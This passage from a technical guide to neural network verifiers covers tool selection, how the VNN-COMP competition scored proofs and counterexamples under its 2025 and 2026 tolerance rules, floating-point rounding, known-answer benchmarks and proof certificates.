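5. Run the remaining tools on a sample of the user's own queries. The sample should include every type of network and the full range of input regions, since both can change which tool is best. Start with default settings and a limit of a minute or two, and count proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and errors separately. Many errors suggest a compatibility problem that more time won't fix.

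6. Keep the tool that solves the most, and add a second only if it solves queries that the first one misses. On MNIST, König and colleagues gave VeriNet and nnenum half an hour each per query, and together they solved 1,817 queries. VeriNet alone solved 1,799 in an hour. For CIFAR-10, combining VeriNet with Neurify raised the total from 915 to 963.

7. Tune the chosen tool last. Use one part of the sample to choose the settings and another to test them, because settings that suit one set of queries may not suit the next.

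The programs DNNV and CAISAR can send one property to several verifiers. According to the first CAISAR paper, CAISAR can also combine the verifiers' answers, which DNNV could not do in 2022. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a framework for running several verifiers as a portfolio. With any of these tools, it is worth also running a few queries directly in each verifier to check that the translation hasn't made them slower or changed the answers.

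## Checking whether a verifier's answer is right

A verifier that returns sat also returns an input, and the user can run the network on it to see whether the property fails. An unsat answer covers more inputs than anyone could run, and most verifiers return no proof that another program could check. The user has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program and may have bugs.

Running the network on the returned inputs should have exposed the false counterexamples that Marabou's Python interface gave for ACAS Xu. If the verified file is a merged network, the user should run the counterexample on the separate, deployed networks. For a monotonicity query built by self-composition, this means running the original network on both inputs in the pair and comparing the outputs.

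### What a comparison of tools can detect

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers. Ladner and colleagues require a tool that claims a violation to supply a counterexample. They run that input through the network themselves and ignore any output values the tool reported. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered unsat (no violation exists) loses points. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, every unsat answer earns full points, even if it is wrong.

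A program that answered unsat to every query without opening the network would have scored around 475 in total in 2026, ahead of SobolBox. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one gains, so this program gains points on any benchmark where fewer than one instance in 16 has a known counterexample. No tool found a counterexample on ViT, YOLO, NN4Sys or VGGNet16, so the program would have scored 100 on each, plus about 73 on LinearizeNN.

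### How a tolerance of one millionth changed the 2025 results

In 2025, the organisers noticed that rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the property on a team's machine might narrowly satisfy it on the organisers'. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 0.000001.

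| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |

Each tool gained as many wrong answers as it lost accepted proofs, and its number of accepted counterexamples did not change. So the stricter scoring apparently still gave points for borderline counterexamples but did not use them to refute proofs. With the tolerance, they counted as refutations.

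Without the tolerance, tools that contradicted each other could both earn points. On the 1,080 safeNLP queries, SobolBox, which bases its unsat answers on sampling, received credit for 795 proofs, and α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 counterexamples. These add up to 1,442, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 362 queries.

NNV fell below nnenum in the ranking because of the CIFAR100 benchmark. Of its 200 instances, NNV had accepted proofs on 190 and α,β-CROWN had accepted counterexamples on 29, so at least 19 instances had both. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as wrong. Its points on CIFAR100 fell from 1,900 to 171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140, which reduced its score there from 100 to 0. Its total score fell from 796.4 to 697.3, while nnenum's rose slightly from 740.3 to 740.8.

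These proofs may not all have been wrong, because a tolerance lets an input count as a counterexample even if it doesn't violate the property. The two-neuron network from the first section is robust for every ε below 0.4. At ε = 0.3999999, its smallest margin is 0.0000002, so unsat is the correct answer. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, an input with that margin counts as a counterexample, and a verifier with a correct proof loses 150 points.

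### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers treated inputs and outputs differently. They ran each submitted input on a CPU with fixed versions of the software and judged it as follows.

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Tool that answered sat | Tools that answered unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the specification | Exact violation | 10 points | Lose 150 points |
| Exactly within the specification | Violation only if the output may be off by up to 0.0001 | 10 points | Keep their points |
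| Exactly within the specification | No violation | Loses 150 points | Keep their points |
| Outside the specification | Any | Loses 150 points | Keep their points |

A borderline counterexample can no longer make another tool lose credit for a correct proof. But two tools that give contradictory answers can still both get full points, as seems to have happened on the cruise-control benchmark. In the example with ε = 0.3999999, a tool that submitted the input with the smallest margin would score as much as one that proved the property. The new output tolerance is also 100 times the 2025 tolerance.

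The rule on inputs can penalise a tool that has found a real violation but doesn't allow for rounding. At ε = 0.5, the input (0.6, −0.1) is a counterexample for the two-neuron network and lies on the edge of the region. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to −0.1 is about −0.1000000015, so a tool that writes out this value submits an input just outside the region. Moving the input slightly inwards, to (0.6, −0.09), avoids the problem and still gives the wrong class.

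Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their own run of the network also involves rounding, so its result can differ from the exact mathematical value that many verifiers analyze. A counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one version of the software and invalid in another. Using one fixed version makes the competition's verdict reproducible, but such an input may still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

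### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples. Suppose a neuron computes x + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216, where x lies between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove it is always at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. If the computer adds from left to right, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the result is 0 for every x in the range. If it adds the two large numbers first, the result is x.

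Real networks rarely contain such large constants, so their rounding errors are usually far smaller and matter mainly when the proven margin is close to zero. But the network file alone still doesn't determine the output, because the order of additions depends on the software and the processor. GPUs often use a different order from CPUs.

Many verifiers ignore such rounding. The 2025 competition provided direct evidence that this matters, when the same file and the same input gave different verdicts on different machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* tested whether someone could exploit this gap by building networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier it tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, we can't infer from this result how often a proof about an ordinary network fails.

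Relational properties also depend on the assumption that both runs use the same arithmetic. In theory, a monotone network may give two inputs exactly the same score. If one run is on a GPU and the other on a CPU, the scores may differ in the last digit, in the direction that violates monotonicity.

A user can reduce the risk by having the verifier prove that the margin is above 0.001 rather than just above zero, for example by subtracting 0.001 from the margin in the last layer. This guarantees the result for the deployed program only if someone also shows that the total rounding error, including the verifier's own, stays below 0.001.

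### Tests with known answers

A false proof is easier to catch if the tester already knows the right answer. SAT ReLU, the benchmark of encoded logic formulas from the first section, provides known answers for 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, each with 2 to 100 variables.

Each clause of such a formula joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, so ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A second output has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. For each variable x, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum of these terms is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1. The query is whether some input makes the first output at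 least 1 and the second at most 0. This construction needs one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, the same number as the benchmark's networks.

In 2025, SobolBox found 10 of the 50 counterexamples and gave 33 wrong answers. Its developer has since added a separate search for inputs of this kind, which never returns unsat. In 2026, SobolBox found 49 counterexamples and gave no wrong answers, while SuperSimple gave 14 and CORA gave one. The published results don't show whether a wrong answer was a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Invalid counterexamples are easy to produce here. For example, an input of 0.99 instead of 1 makes the second output positive, so it is not a valid counterexample.

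*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. It trains each network to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance and to classify most other inputs correctly and robustly. Standard attacks then fail to find the planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and a sound verifier can't succeed. The original benchmark, with 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

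The competition uses a smaller version. In 2025, every instance had a counterexample. This was stated in the published description, so a team could avoid errors by making its tool never return unsat. The 2026 version appears to mix true and false properties. The table shows the results on its 60 instances.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
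| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Five tools proved exactly 14 properties, which suggests that the other 46 are false. SuperSimple, which searches only with projected gradient descent, found none of the counterexamples, so they are hard to find with that attack.

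These tests can reveal a bug, but passing them doesn't show that a verifier is sound. Both benchmarks also use one network per query, so they don't test the code that handles several networks.

The verifier ACT can check its bounds without a known answer by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with those bounds. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, the bounds on h₁ are 0.8 and 1.2. If any input in the region gave h₁ = 1.25, the bounds would be wrong, even if the final answer happened to be right. Sampling can miss such errors, and ACT still gave ten wrong answers in 2026, seven on Dist Shift and three on ACAS Xu.

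### What a proof certificate contains

A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a proof tree that reproduces the verifier's search. Each leaf is one case in that search and contains a list of numbers that the checking program uses to confirm that the case has no counterexample.

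For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, the tree has two leaves, one for each sign of x₁ − x₂. The certificate combines known inequalities to get a lower bound on the margin.

| Case | Margin | Inequalities combined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ | 2 × (x₂ ≥ 0.1) | Margin at least 0.2 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 × (x₁ ≥ 0.3) plus 1 × (x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0) | Margin at least 0.6 |

Only the multipliers need storing, here 2 for the first leaf and 2 and 1 for the second. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general rule. Suppose a case is described by linear inequalities Av ≤ b, and the claim is that gᵀv ≤ β. A certificate is a list λ of non-negative fractions for which

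λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β.

Multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number preserves its direction, so gᵀv = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb ≤ β. Finding λ may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can do this with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

A checker has to confirm four things:

1. The cases cover the whole region. Each split must include both signs of the same neuron's sum.
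2. The multipliers at each leaf rule out a counterexample, using only inequalities that hold in that case. The second leaf may use x₁ ≤ x₂, but the first may not.
3. Every intermediate conclusion about a neuron is valid. In the example, the first neuron needs no split because its sum is at least 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. *PICID* (2025) calls such a step a bound-tightening lemma. It consists of a bound with its own multipliers and a rule for what the bound implies about the ReLU. A lemma applies only in the part of the tree below the point where the verifier learned it.
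4. The equations and inequalities describe the network and query that the user supplied.

With certificates, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Marabou has a built-in checker for its proofs, and another has been written in the theorem prover Imandra. A checker written in a theorem prover is more independent of the verifier, and its developers can prove that it is correct.

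### What certificates cost and cover

The main drawback of proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Recording a whole proof may therefore take a lot of memory even for a small network. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, a proof tree with a million leaves would take roughly 2.4 gigabytes if each leaf stored one eight-byte number per neuron, not counting the lemmas.

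Certificates can also save work during the search. Suppose the verifier has made ten splits to reach a leaf, but the leaf's certificate uses the conditions from only two of them. Those two conditions alone rule out a counterexample, so the verifier can skip every other branch that contains both. *PICID* uses proofs to learn from conflicts in this way.

The competition does not yet require certificates, though its organisers named them as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years but, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, does not produce certificates. Marabou, the best-documented verifier that does, entered in neither year. For now, users often have to choose between the fastest verifier and one whose proofs they can check.

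A merged network poses no special difficulty for a certificate if it contains only linear operations and ReLUs, because the check doesn't depend on which network each neuron came from. The sines and cosines in ml4acopf would need additional proof rules. The certificate would cover only the merged file, so checking it wouldn't catch an error in the merging.

A certificate for a query with several networks is meaningful only if there is agreement on what the query means. Roy and colleagues say that the lack of a formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 held back work on certificates. Version 2.0 gives queries a formal semantics, but the ONNX files that describe the networks still lack one. The simplest certificate for such a query would treat the networks as one large system of equations. That would suit a verifier that bounds each network separately, but tools such as VeryDiff and RaVeN also bound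 the differences between neurons. A checker for their proofs would also need rules for those steps, such as the rule that applying ReLU to two numbers never increases the distance between them.
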